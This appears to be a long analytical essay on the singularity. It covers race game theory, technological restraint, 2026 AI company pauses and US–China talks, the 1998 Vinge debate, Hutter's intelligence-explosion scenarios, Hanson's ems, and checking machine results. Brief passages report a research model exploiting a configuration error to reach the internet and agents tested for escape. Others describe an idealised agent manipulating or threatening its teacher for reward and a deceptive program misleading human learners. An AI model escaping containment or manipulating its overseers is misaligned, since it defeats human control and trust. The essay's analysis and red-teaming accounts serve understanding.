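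A second developer in the race may also increase the danger. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent with one developer racing and 80 percent with two, A's expected payoff is 0.4 if it joins B's race and 0.5 if it stays out. It then makes sense for A to hold back unilaterally, even if A cares only about itself.

### Trust, inspection and the size of the lead

A developer's promise to hold back is poor evidence that it will. In the second table, a developer that secretly plans to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races, so it benefits if a false promise persuades its rival to hold back. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about this kind of game. Rivals therefore need a way to check on each other, such as inspectors who can see what a data centre is doing.

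Inspection can help developers hold back even in the prisoner's dilemma if they face the choice repeatedly. A developer that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 once. If its rival finds out and races from then on, the cheater gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the developer cares little about the future or expects the game to end soon. But if a head start of a few weeks would decide the race permanently, there are no later rounds. A very strong feedback loop would therefore make agreements both more necessary and harder to keep.

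A developer that is ahead can also hold back alone for a while without losing its lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of proposals by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Amodei estimated that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, one company could hold back for a few months at most, and all the American companies together for perhaps a year. A longer delay would require China's agreement or some way of slowing China down.

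### The case that technology sets its own course

Some people think that agreements make no difference because someone will make an invention once the conditions for it exist. The regenerative receiver, an early radio that ran just below the point where it would start to howl, is a good example. Edwin Armstrong, Lee de Forest, Irving Langmuir and Alexander Meissner all claimed to have invented it in the early 1910s, and the American courts didn't settle the dispute until 1934. If any one of them had kept the idea to himself, radio would have developed in much the same way.

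In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) used simultaneous discovery as evidence that technology follows a fixed sequence. He thought the steam mill had to come after the hand mill, and nuclear power after electricity. He added that technology seldom skips steps. Nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, for example. He also said that scientists can often predict in general terms what will be possible decades ahead.

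Heilbroner explained the sequence of inventions by what people know and can make. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in ancient times, but a useful one required an industry that could cast large iron cylinders accurately. Even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder.

Heilbroner claimed this fixed sequence of technologies only for societies interested in developing them. Even if the order of steps is fixed, no one has to take the next one. As an example of people choosing differently, he noted that manufacturers in France and England tried interchangeable parts before Americans did, but the method took root only in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

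His conclusion was milder than his title suggests. He recommended "soft determinism" about the influence of machines on social relations. He thought technology seemed to run by itself mainly because the institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary. He wrote that it would continue to seem that way until people achieved "a degree of public control over technology far greater than anything that now exists".

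Simultaneous invention shows that one person's refusal makes little difference. It doesn't show what would happen if everyone refused, because all the inventors in these cases wanted the device. The blog post *technological inevitability* (2008) adds that people can often use the same discovery in several ways. It cites Thomas Hughes's history of electric power, in which the basic science could have led to different machines. All the industrial countries still adopted electric power, so this history is better evidence that people can choose a technology's form than that they can do without it. But choosing the form may be enough to prevent or delay a singularity, if people could have very useful AI without letting it build its successors unaided.

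The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He expects people to obtain every important basic capability that a possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. He doesn't say when. The conjecture would be false if people maintained a ban on one technology forever while other research continued.

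A permanent ban would be hard to maintain unless its yearly risk of failure kept falling. A ban with a constant 2 percent chance of failing each year has a 36 percent chance of lasting fifty years and a 13 percent chance of lasting a century, and it will almost certainly fail eventually. If the risk instead starts at 2 percent and falls by a tenth every year as inspectors get better at their work, the yearly risks add up to only 20 percentage points, and the ban has about an 82 percent chance of never failing. Cheaper computing would raise the risk, since each year more people could afford to break the ban.

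### Technologies that people held back

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared the experiments could create dangerous microbes. Scientists largely complied until February 1975, when those attending a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to go ahead. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin from genetically engineered bacteria. The moratorium delayed some research by about seven months and prevented very little.

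Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Dozens of countries have since outlawed the cloning of human babies, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Chinese scientists reported cloning monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty probably isn't the only reason there are no known human clones. But human cloning is a poor test of Vinge's argument, because a country gains no obvious advantage over its rivals by cloning a child.

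Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, collected cases of technological restraint in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. One of her better examples is the genetic modification of people, which might make a country more competitive. A 1997 European convention forbids heritable changes to the human genome, and more than two dozen states have ratified it. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but hardly anyone pursues such changes there either. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison. Even this example differs from AI, because the advantage from modifying people would take about twenty years to arrive, while the owner of better software can use it the same day.

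Biological weapons are a closer match, because a government might expect an advantage in war from them. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and most countries have joined a 1972 treaty that bans the weapons. The treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing it. This supports Vinge's view that somebody will cheat, at least when others can't check.

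*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) uses nuclear power as its main example of a valuable technology that people gave up, calling it effectively illegal everywhere. That is an exaggeration, since more than 400 reactors are running and China is building more. Borretti's point about nuclear weapons is stronger. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted them, and their spread would have looked more inevitable than superintelligence does now. But nine countries did acquire them. Stopping most countries is enough to limit proliferation, whereas a single successful developer could start an intelligence explosion.

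### Inevitable by when

Borretti mainly objects that "inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity. Almost anything may happen over a million years, but this gives nobody a reason to build superintelligence now, just as knowing that they will die gives people no reason to die today. He suggests that anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable should say within how many years, such as ten.

Borretti denies that claim because so few people can advance the technology. He counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and progress requires them to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. This makes a near-term halt easier than if a lone genius could do the work on a laptop. The count of two seems too low, given Google's resources, and the concentration may not last. Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of repeating what the leaders have done, so a government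 that wants to rely on this concentration has to act while it exists.

Borretti also answers the prisoner's dilemma. He argues that if people in the West can understand that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, people in China can too, and neither side wants to destroy itself. His argument replaces the first payoff table with the second. The argument is good if both governments come to share his opinion of the danger, but it doesn't show that they will, or that they will trust each other.

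Fisher and Severini attribute the dispute about inevitability to different ways of reading history. They ask whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that slow them, but they don't think science can prove the answers. The historian Henry Adams derived a law of acceleration from the growth of coal production, and by 1909 he expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Readers will see him as a slightly early pioneer if they think history has one direction, and otherwise as someone who extended a graph too far.

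They also criticise writers who treat technology as if it had a will of its own. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, attributes its advance partly to demand, costs and executives' incentives, all of which people can change. But in their reading, he still presents technology as following its own fate. This is also a fair criticism of Land, who called mankind capital's temporary host.

Fisher and Severini probably go too far in separating the dispute from technical evidence. Whether innovations outpace bottlenecks is close to the question of returns to research, which economists can at least partly measure. Their point is stronger about prevention, because nobody can determine from measurements of chips or software whether two governments will keep a treaty.

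### What the AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Either payoff table would predict this choice for a developer that expects its rivals to race.

The company later offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because some rival would always refuse. A developer in an assurance game would make such an offer sincerely, but a developer with no intention of slowing down might also make it, since neither would have to slow down until every rival agreed.

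In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The signers, who included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone at once. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge is useful in an assurance game, where developers may race only because each misjudges what the others want.

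On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. The four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out that the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, and blamed the lack of a coordinated effort on competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump.

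On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that two months later there were no new laws or real enforcement. A voluntary accord can show that the companies want the same thing, but it can't protect a company that keeps its word from one that breaks it.

Some companies did stop work on their own. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems, and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Outside evaluators had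 also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the company's fixes.

Anthropic's delay was longer, and the company said no incident had caused it. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reported on 30 November that Amodei, in a sequel to his September essay, had announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and that Amodei promised to extend the pause if he wasn't satisfied with the progress on security.

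Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The author concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is some evidence that the delay was real, though a rival deciding whether to hold back would want stronger evidence.

These pauses count against the view that no competitor will ever give up time. But a company with a lead of a few months could pause this long and easily stay ahead, so they don't show that a company would accept falling behind. Not every company paused, either. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

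In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law requiring every leading American developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research. A wait lengthens each cycle without weakening the feedback, so it is more like the late neutrons that slow a reactor's response than the control rod Amodei compared it to.

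If a generation takes three months to build, the wait would lengthen the cycle to five or six months. With the same improvement per generation, the growth rate would fall by 40 to 50 percent. The wait would also set a minimum cycle length, and according to Ord's result, a loop with such a minimum can't reach infinity by a finite date. Such a law could therefore rule out a finite-time singularity among the companies that obeyed it, provided they couldn't avoid the wait by improving a model without training a new one. It would not rule out an intelligence explosion, because machines could still far surpass people after enough generations.

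OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to prevention on the same day. They called for shared limits on how much more intelligent than people a system may become, and said companies should prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. A permanent limit would prevent an intelligence explosion, but they seem to have intended a series of checks. Setting any such limit would also require a scale for intelligence, and there is no agreed scale.

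The proposals met opposition from both directions. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to follow the rules and small ones couldn't. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. He thought making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

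Amodei had written that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, so much of his disagreement with Lifland is about how dangerous AI is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that how large the risks are depends on what the people who build AI and the societies that govern it choose to do. If good choices can make the risk very small, winning may look better than mutual restraint, as in the first payoff table. Otherwise, the second table is a better description.

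The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic races partly to set an example of responsible practice, but that its racing also gives other companies a reason to race. A developer's good intentions don't change the payoff tables if its rivals see only how fast it is going.

### Washington and Beijing

None of the American measures would bind China. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet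 by November.

Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. Shared tests could still be important, because if both governments saw the same dangerous behaviour in their own models, their estimates of the danger might converge, as an assurance game requires.

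The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the wider summit the United States opposed global regulation that might stifle the technology. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* gives a fuller version of his speech, in which he also said that AI had some negative aspects that people needed to be careful with.

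Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement shows that rivals can accept a common rule when both fear the same accident. But it limits only how they use AI in war, so either country could keep it while training models as fast as possible.

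Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. If the limits work, they lengthen the American lead and give American companies more time to be careful. But they also give China a reason to think the United States means to win, which makes China less likely to trust an American offer to hold back.

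## What could be known about the time after it

Governments that want to hold back superhuman machines and companies that want to build them first both have some idea of what such machines would do. If Vinge's "opaque wall" hides everything after the singularity, neither has any basis for that idea. Critics tested his claim most thoroughly in 1998. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and the argument continued for two weeks on the Extropians' email list.

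### The 1998 debate

Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person. In his replies, he noted that the commentators mostly attacked a different claim, that people could know nothing about superhuman minds.

Nick Bostrom thought Vinge had treated three separate claims as one: that progress would become extremely fast, that machines would surpass people, and that the result would be unpredictable. He accepted that the first two might be true without the third. He predicted, for example, that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several independent superintelligences, he expected economics to explain some of their behaviour.

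Bostrom also argued that if the builders make no serious mistake, the machines will have their builders' values and enough power to arrange the world to suit those values. A forecaster could therefore predict more by listing the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and working out where each leads. Bostrom admitted that this might be very hard. Even someone who knew that the machines' goal was to produce as much pleasure as possible might not know what arrangement of matter would achieve it, or be able to imagine living in such a world.

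The weak point is the assumption of "no serious mistake". Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence that turns the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anybody would build such a machine. He later took accidents of this kind much more seriously, and treated them as a central danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If builders can't reliably choose a machine's values, their own values are a poor guide to the future.

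Robin Hanson attacked Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand us because it can't think abstractly at all, not because it is a certain distance below us on a scale. People can think abstractly, and they already have general theories of language, logic and computation that apply to minds unlike their own. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. In an earlier email headed *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that there was "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible.

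Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still had an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he was prepared to defend only the claim that they would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He also described a superhuman mind that people might understand fairly well. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a person's, but its intuition would be extraordinarily good because far more would be happening unconsciously.

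In a debate with colleagues, Hal Finney went further and argued that even insects can predict some things about people. A butterfly doesn't know what a person is thinking, but it flies away from large animals, and this is a successful prediction because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches benefit from living with us. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict simple things about far greater minds.

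His example also shows how far such predictions can be trusted. Insects avoid large animals because they evolved among them for millions of years, and those that didn't avoid them died. That history didn't prepare them for insecticide. Similarly, a simple model of a greater mind can work for years and then fail completely when that mind does something new.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

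Suppose a club chess player with an Elo rating of 1,700 plays a grandmaster rated 2,500. The grandmaster should win at least 98 games in a hundred, and anyone who knows the ratings can predict this.

The club player can't predict the grandmaster's moves. If he could always name the best move, he could play it himself and would be a grandmaster too. Suppose he guesses the next move correctly 40 percent of the time, which is generous. His chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game is 0.4^40, or about one in eight million billion.

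Yudkowsky has often used chess to argue that we can predict what a greater mind will achieve without predicting how. The strong form of the event-horizon view is that knowing what a greater mind will do requires being at least as intelligent. This is true of a strong player's moves but not of the result, because the player can reach checkmate by an enormous number of routes. A club player can predict that a grandmaster will win without knowing the route, as long as he knows that the grandmaster wants to win and that the opponent can't stop him.

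Predicting the outcome of a contest from the players' abilities requires knowing what they want and that one is more capable than the other. Either condition can fail. A grandmaster giving his daughter a lesson may want her to win, and a spectator might not notice until late in the game. If two grandmasters have the same rating, the ratings give no reason to bet on either, however much better both are than the person betting. So this method doesn't help much in predicting a contest between equally capable machines, even for someone who knows exactly what each one wants.

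Someone who can predict checkmate may still not know which pieces will be left on the board. A person who asks what superhuman machines would do usually wants to know what would happen to people, who may be more like the pawns than the players. If the machines' goals aren't about people, we can't infer what would happen to people from knowing that the machines will succeed.

Some of a machine's behaviour may be predictable without knowing its final goal. A chess player usually wants to keep her queen, whatever her plan. Energy and computing power would be useful for almost any purpose, so machines with very different aims might all try to acquire them.

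In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) reached a similar conclusion by considering competition between programs. He argued that programs that seek resources will get more of them and make more copies of themselves, so a society of competing programs would soon consist mainly of resource-seekers, whatever goals it began with. This is a real forecast, though it depends on the competition continuing. Hutter allowed that a single mind, or a society under one strong government, could turn out quite differently.

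### What Hutter's observers would see

Hutter asked what an intelligence explosion would look like to the people and machines who lived through it. He imagined a society of software minds in a simulated world, perhaps starting with scans of human brains. He called these minds "insiders" and biological people who take no part "outsiders".

In what Hutter called an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. Outsiders can at first record what happens and study it in slow motion, but they fall further behind until their recorders are too slow and they can measure only coarse properties such as heat. Hutter doubted that they would still connect what they saw with intelligence. Vinge had similarly suggested in 1998 that people might mistake a superhuman mind for another force of nature.

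In an outward explosion, the insiders keep turning more matter into the same kind of computer, so outsiders would have to compete with them for resources. Hutter thought that the outsiders would lose, and that the expansion could become too fast for them to escape.

Hutter gave a mathematical argument for why outsiders would stop understanding the insiders. Compressing data saves memory, so the insiders have good reason to do it, and maximally compressed data is indistinguishable from random noise.

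Suppose, for example, that someone keeps a record of a million days, writing 0 for a dry day and 1 for a wet one. Each day has a one in ten chance of being wet, independently of the rest. Anybody who looks at the record will notice that it is mostly zeros. The best possible code shortens it to about 469,000 digits by using very few digits for long dry spells. In the shortened record, ones and zeros are equally common, and no digit helps a reader guess the next. If one did, a better code could shorten the record further. Without the code, a reader can't tell the shortened record from a series of coin tosses.

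The insiders' records could be full of meaning and still look random to outsiders. Feedback in a sound system, by contrast, destroys the message but produces a note that an engineer can predict.

The argument applies only to data that the insiders store or send. A chip factory still takes in silicon and gives off heat, however its owners encode their records. Insiders who send messages over unreliable channels also have to add redundancy so the receiver can correct errors, which could leave a pattern for outsiders to find. Insiders might also talk to outsiders in plain language if they had a reason to. Hutter thought they might do so for a while, at a speed people could follow.

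The insiders might not notice an intelligence explosion either. If the extra computing power speeds up their thoughts and surroundings equally, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If the power is used to add more insiders instead, no individual becomes more intelligent. Hutter therefore thought that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from both inside and outside, which is a more careful version of Kelly's claim that nobody can see a transition from within it.

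Outsiders might still detect an explosion by sending the insiders a hard problem every month and recording how long a correct answer took. They would need the insiders' cooperation and a way to check the answers, but they wouldn't need to follow the insiders' thinking.

Hutter also considered the possibility that intelligence has a ceiling, as it does in noughts and crosses, where nobody can improve on perfect play. Near the ceiling, minds would differ only in speed and in how much information they had. If people were already close to it, they could replay the insiders' lives in slow motion and understand them. Hutter doubted people were that close, but said he couldn't rule it out.

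Hutter's candidate for the ceiling is AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that would make the best possible decisions in any computable environment if it had unlimited computing power. No real machine could be AIXI, but if competition pushes machines towards it, researchers can study its definition now to explore how such machines would behave. Hutter thought that AIXI would probably listen to a teacher, but probably also manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. He gave most of these answers informally and said that most of the questions were still open. As in the chess forecast, he reasoned from the agent's goal without knowing its moves.

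### Whether people could understand anything

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argued that no mind could be beyond us in principle, because people can understand anything that anyone can explain if they have enough time and memory. Any general-purpose computer can likewise run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in a similar way, so a machine could surpass us only in speed and memory, which technology could also give us.

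The step from computers to understanding is difficult because a patient clerk could carry out a program line by line on paper without any idea what it was for. Deutsch would answer that people understand things by looking for a higher-level explanation rather than copying every step, as a biologist can explain an eye without listing its atoms. He can also point out that nobody has ever produced an explanation that people couldn't understand. But this is weak evidence, since it is hard to see how we would recognise one.

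Even if Deutsch is right, a machine could make discoveries faster than people could learn them. If it thinks a million times as fast as a person, it would produce a million years' worth of human discoveries every year. Learning is much quicker than discovery, since a student can learn in a year what took mathematicians centuries to find. But even if learning is a thousand times quicker, people would absorb only a thousand years' worth of discoveries each year. They could understand any discovery they chose to study, but most would go unread.

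Deutsch also thinks nobody can predict the content of future discoveries, because anyone who could say now what a discovery will be would already have made it. So his view doesn't imply that people can forecast what comes after a singularity. On his view, people in 2100 may understand everything that happened in 2060, though nobody in 2026 could have foreseen it. He disagrees with the claim that superhuman minds are incomprehensible, but he can accept much of what Vinge said about prediction.

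### Limits on any mind

In the 1998 debate, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that superhuman minds would still be bound by the laws of physics, so they couldn't travel faster than light.

A signal needs at least 0.04 seconds to travel from one side of the Earth to the other. To a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person, this would feel like nearly twelve hours, and a reply would take just as long. Very fast minds would therefore have to be small or work mostly with their neighbours. A society of them spread over the planet would work more like old trading cities that exchanged letters by ship than like a single mind.

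Energy is another limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. If machines used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, they could erase at most about 6 × 10^37 bits a second. Current chips release far more heat than the minimum for each bit they erase. Computers that erase very few bits could in principle avoid this limit, because it applies only to erasing bits.

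The total energy supply is a more immediate constraint. People now use about 20 trillion watts, and sunlight brings roughly 8,500 times as much to the Earth. Energy use can double only about 13 times before it equals all that sunlight. Since machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, outsiders could measure total energy use from that heat, even if every message looked like noise to them.

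Max More, another of the 1998 commentators, pointed out that even very fast minds would have to wait for slow physical experiments. A good enough simulation might replace an experiment, but somebody would have to test the simulation against the real world first.

Vinge replied to Benford that some barriers we regard as immutable may be "misconceptions on our part". That is possible, since physicists have revised basic laws before. But new physics would have to agree with every experiment that has confirmed the old physics, just as Einstein's theory gives nearly the same answers as Newton's for a falling apple. A forecast based on the speed of light is therefore much safer than one based on what machines will want.

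These forecasts mostly say what won't happen. They leave open a huge range of possible worlds, including ones with nobody in them.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson tried to say more in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a world where engineers can scan a human brain and run an emulation of it on a computer. He assumed that these emulations, which he calls "ems", would think and feel much as people do, and applied ordinary economics to them.

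His reasoning about wages shows how the method works. Suppose an em engineer can earn $50 an hour and the hardware to run her costs $1 an hour. Her employer, and anyone else who has a copy of her, can profit by running another. As more copies compete for the same work, pay falls, and employers stop adding copies only when an hour's work earns little more than the $1 it costs. Hanson therefore expected most ems to work hard for about what it cost to run them, even though the economy would be very rich.

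Hanson also expected extremely fast growth, based on a historical pattern that Hutter summarises. The economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth became about 280 times faster in the first jump and 60 times faster in the second. Another jump between those sizes would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson thought a month or even a week was possible. But two jumps are very few to generalise from. Growth at that rate would also soon reach the limit on energy. If energy use doubled every month along with output, the sunlight that reaches the Earth could sustain this for only about 13 months.

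Hanson's description is the best reply to the claim that nothing definite can be said, because it is detailed and readers can check each step against economics they already accept. But he could write it only because he chose minds whose wants we know. An em is an example of what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human mind that runs faster. Vinge could accept the whole book and still say that we could not understand a better kind of mind. The forecast about wages would also fail if governments limited copying, or if one owner controlled all the ems and had no competitors.

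### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Some machines already exceed people in narrow fields, so researchers can test whether people understand them. AlphaZero, made by Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes a search of AlphaZero's neural network that found many of the concepts human players use. AlphaZero and people probably developed some of the same concepts because they were solving the same problem.

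In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They didn't know beforehand what these would be, so they searched the network's internal numbers for patterns that affected its choice of moves. They then tested whether a weaker version of the program could learn each pattern from example positions. Their earlier account, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that 97.6 percent of the patterns failed this test.

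Four leading grandmasters took part in the last stage. They first solved chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all, and all four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

This is good evidence that a person can learn from a machine something that no person taught it. But the experiment was very small. If the puzzles were spread evenly over the three stages, each score depended on 12 to 16 of them, and one more correct answer would raise it by 6 to 8 percentage points. All four grandmasters took the lessons, so there was no untaught group for comparison. Schut and colleagues also describe a case where the learning failed.

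The researchers deliberately picked concepts that were easy to pass on and discarded 97.6 percent, so their results can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The discarded concepts weren't necessarily beyond human understanding, though, because a program, rather than a person, had failed to learn them.

AlphaZero was also unusually easy to study. It stayed the same while researchers studied it, they could read every number in its network, and they knew its only goal. A machine that redesigned itself every few weeks would have changed before anyone finished the lessons. The grandmasters picked up a few of AlphaZero's ideas, but they remained far weaker players and did not learn to predict its games.

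### Proofs that people can check without following them

In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that probably nobody but himself would ever know which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799. They are 89,681 and 96,079. Finding them by hand takes a very long time, but anyone can check them in a few minutes. If superhuman machines produce results that are hard to find but easy to check, people can be sure the results are right without being able to find them.

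Mathematicians faced this situation on a large scale in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. An expert who needed a month to referee each manuscript would take about sixty years to referee them all.

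International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain puzzles. According to the article, mathematicians hadn't confirmed the best-known claims.

OpenAI published many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step against the rules of logic. A person who trusts the checking program doesn't have to follow the proof, but does have to check that the theorem's statement means what it should. For example, a theorem about all numbers with some property is worthless if, because of a mistake in the definition, no number has that property. Quartz (2026) reported that an earlier set of ten proofs, which OpenAI released in August, had no unchecked steps.

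The October release was less complete. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version. People still had to read the arguments for the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

Lean can show that a theorem is true, but not how somebody found the proof. OpenAI says nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt, and people have to take the company's word about what its model can do. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

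In his 1998 replies, Vinge said he had once suggested that after a singularity, people might achieve any goal they could state, if success could be measured objectively, though he accepted that there were exceptions. Proofs in Lean fit this suggestion well because people choose the question, the machine finds an answer, and a simple program confirms it. Many practical questions don't fit it. Nobody can write "this new economy will be good for people" as a statement that Lean could check, and a machine's guarantee about its future behaviour can't be checked until someone has said exactly which behaviour is forbidden.

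People can check a formal proof without having to trust the machine that wrote it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had to trust that these were the best the program could find. A deceptive program could have shown them bad moves, and they might not have noticed. Lean would reject a false proof whether the error was deliberate or accidental, as long as its checking program was sound and people had written the statement correctly.
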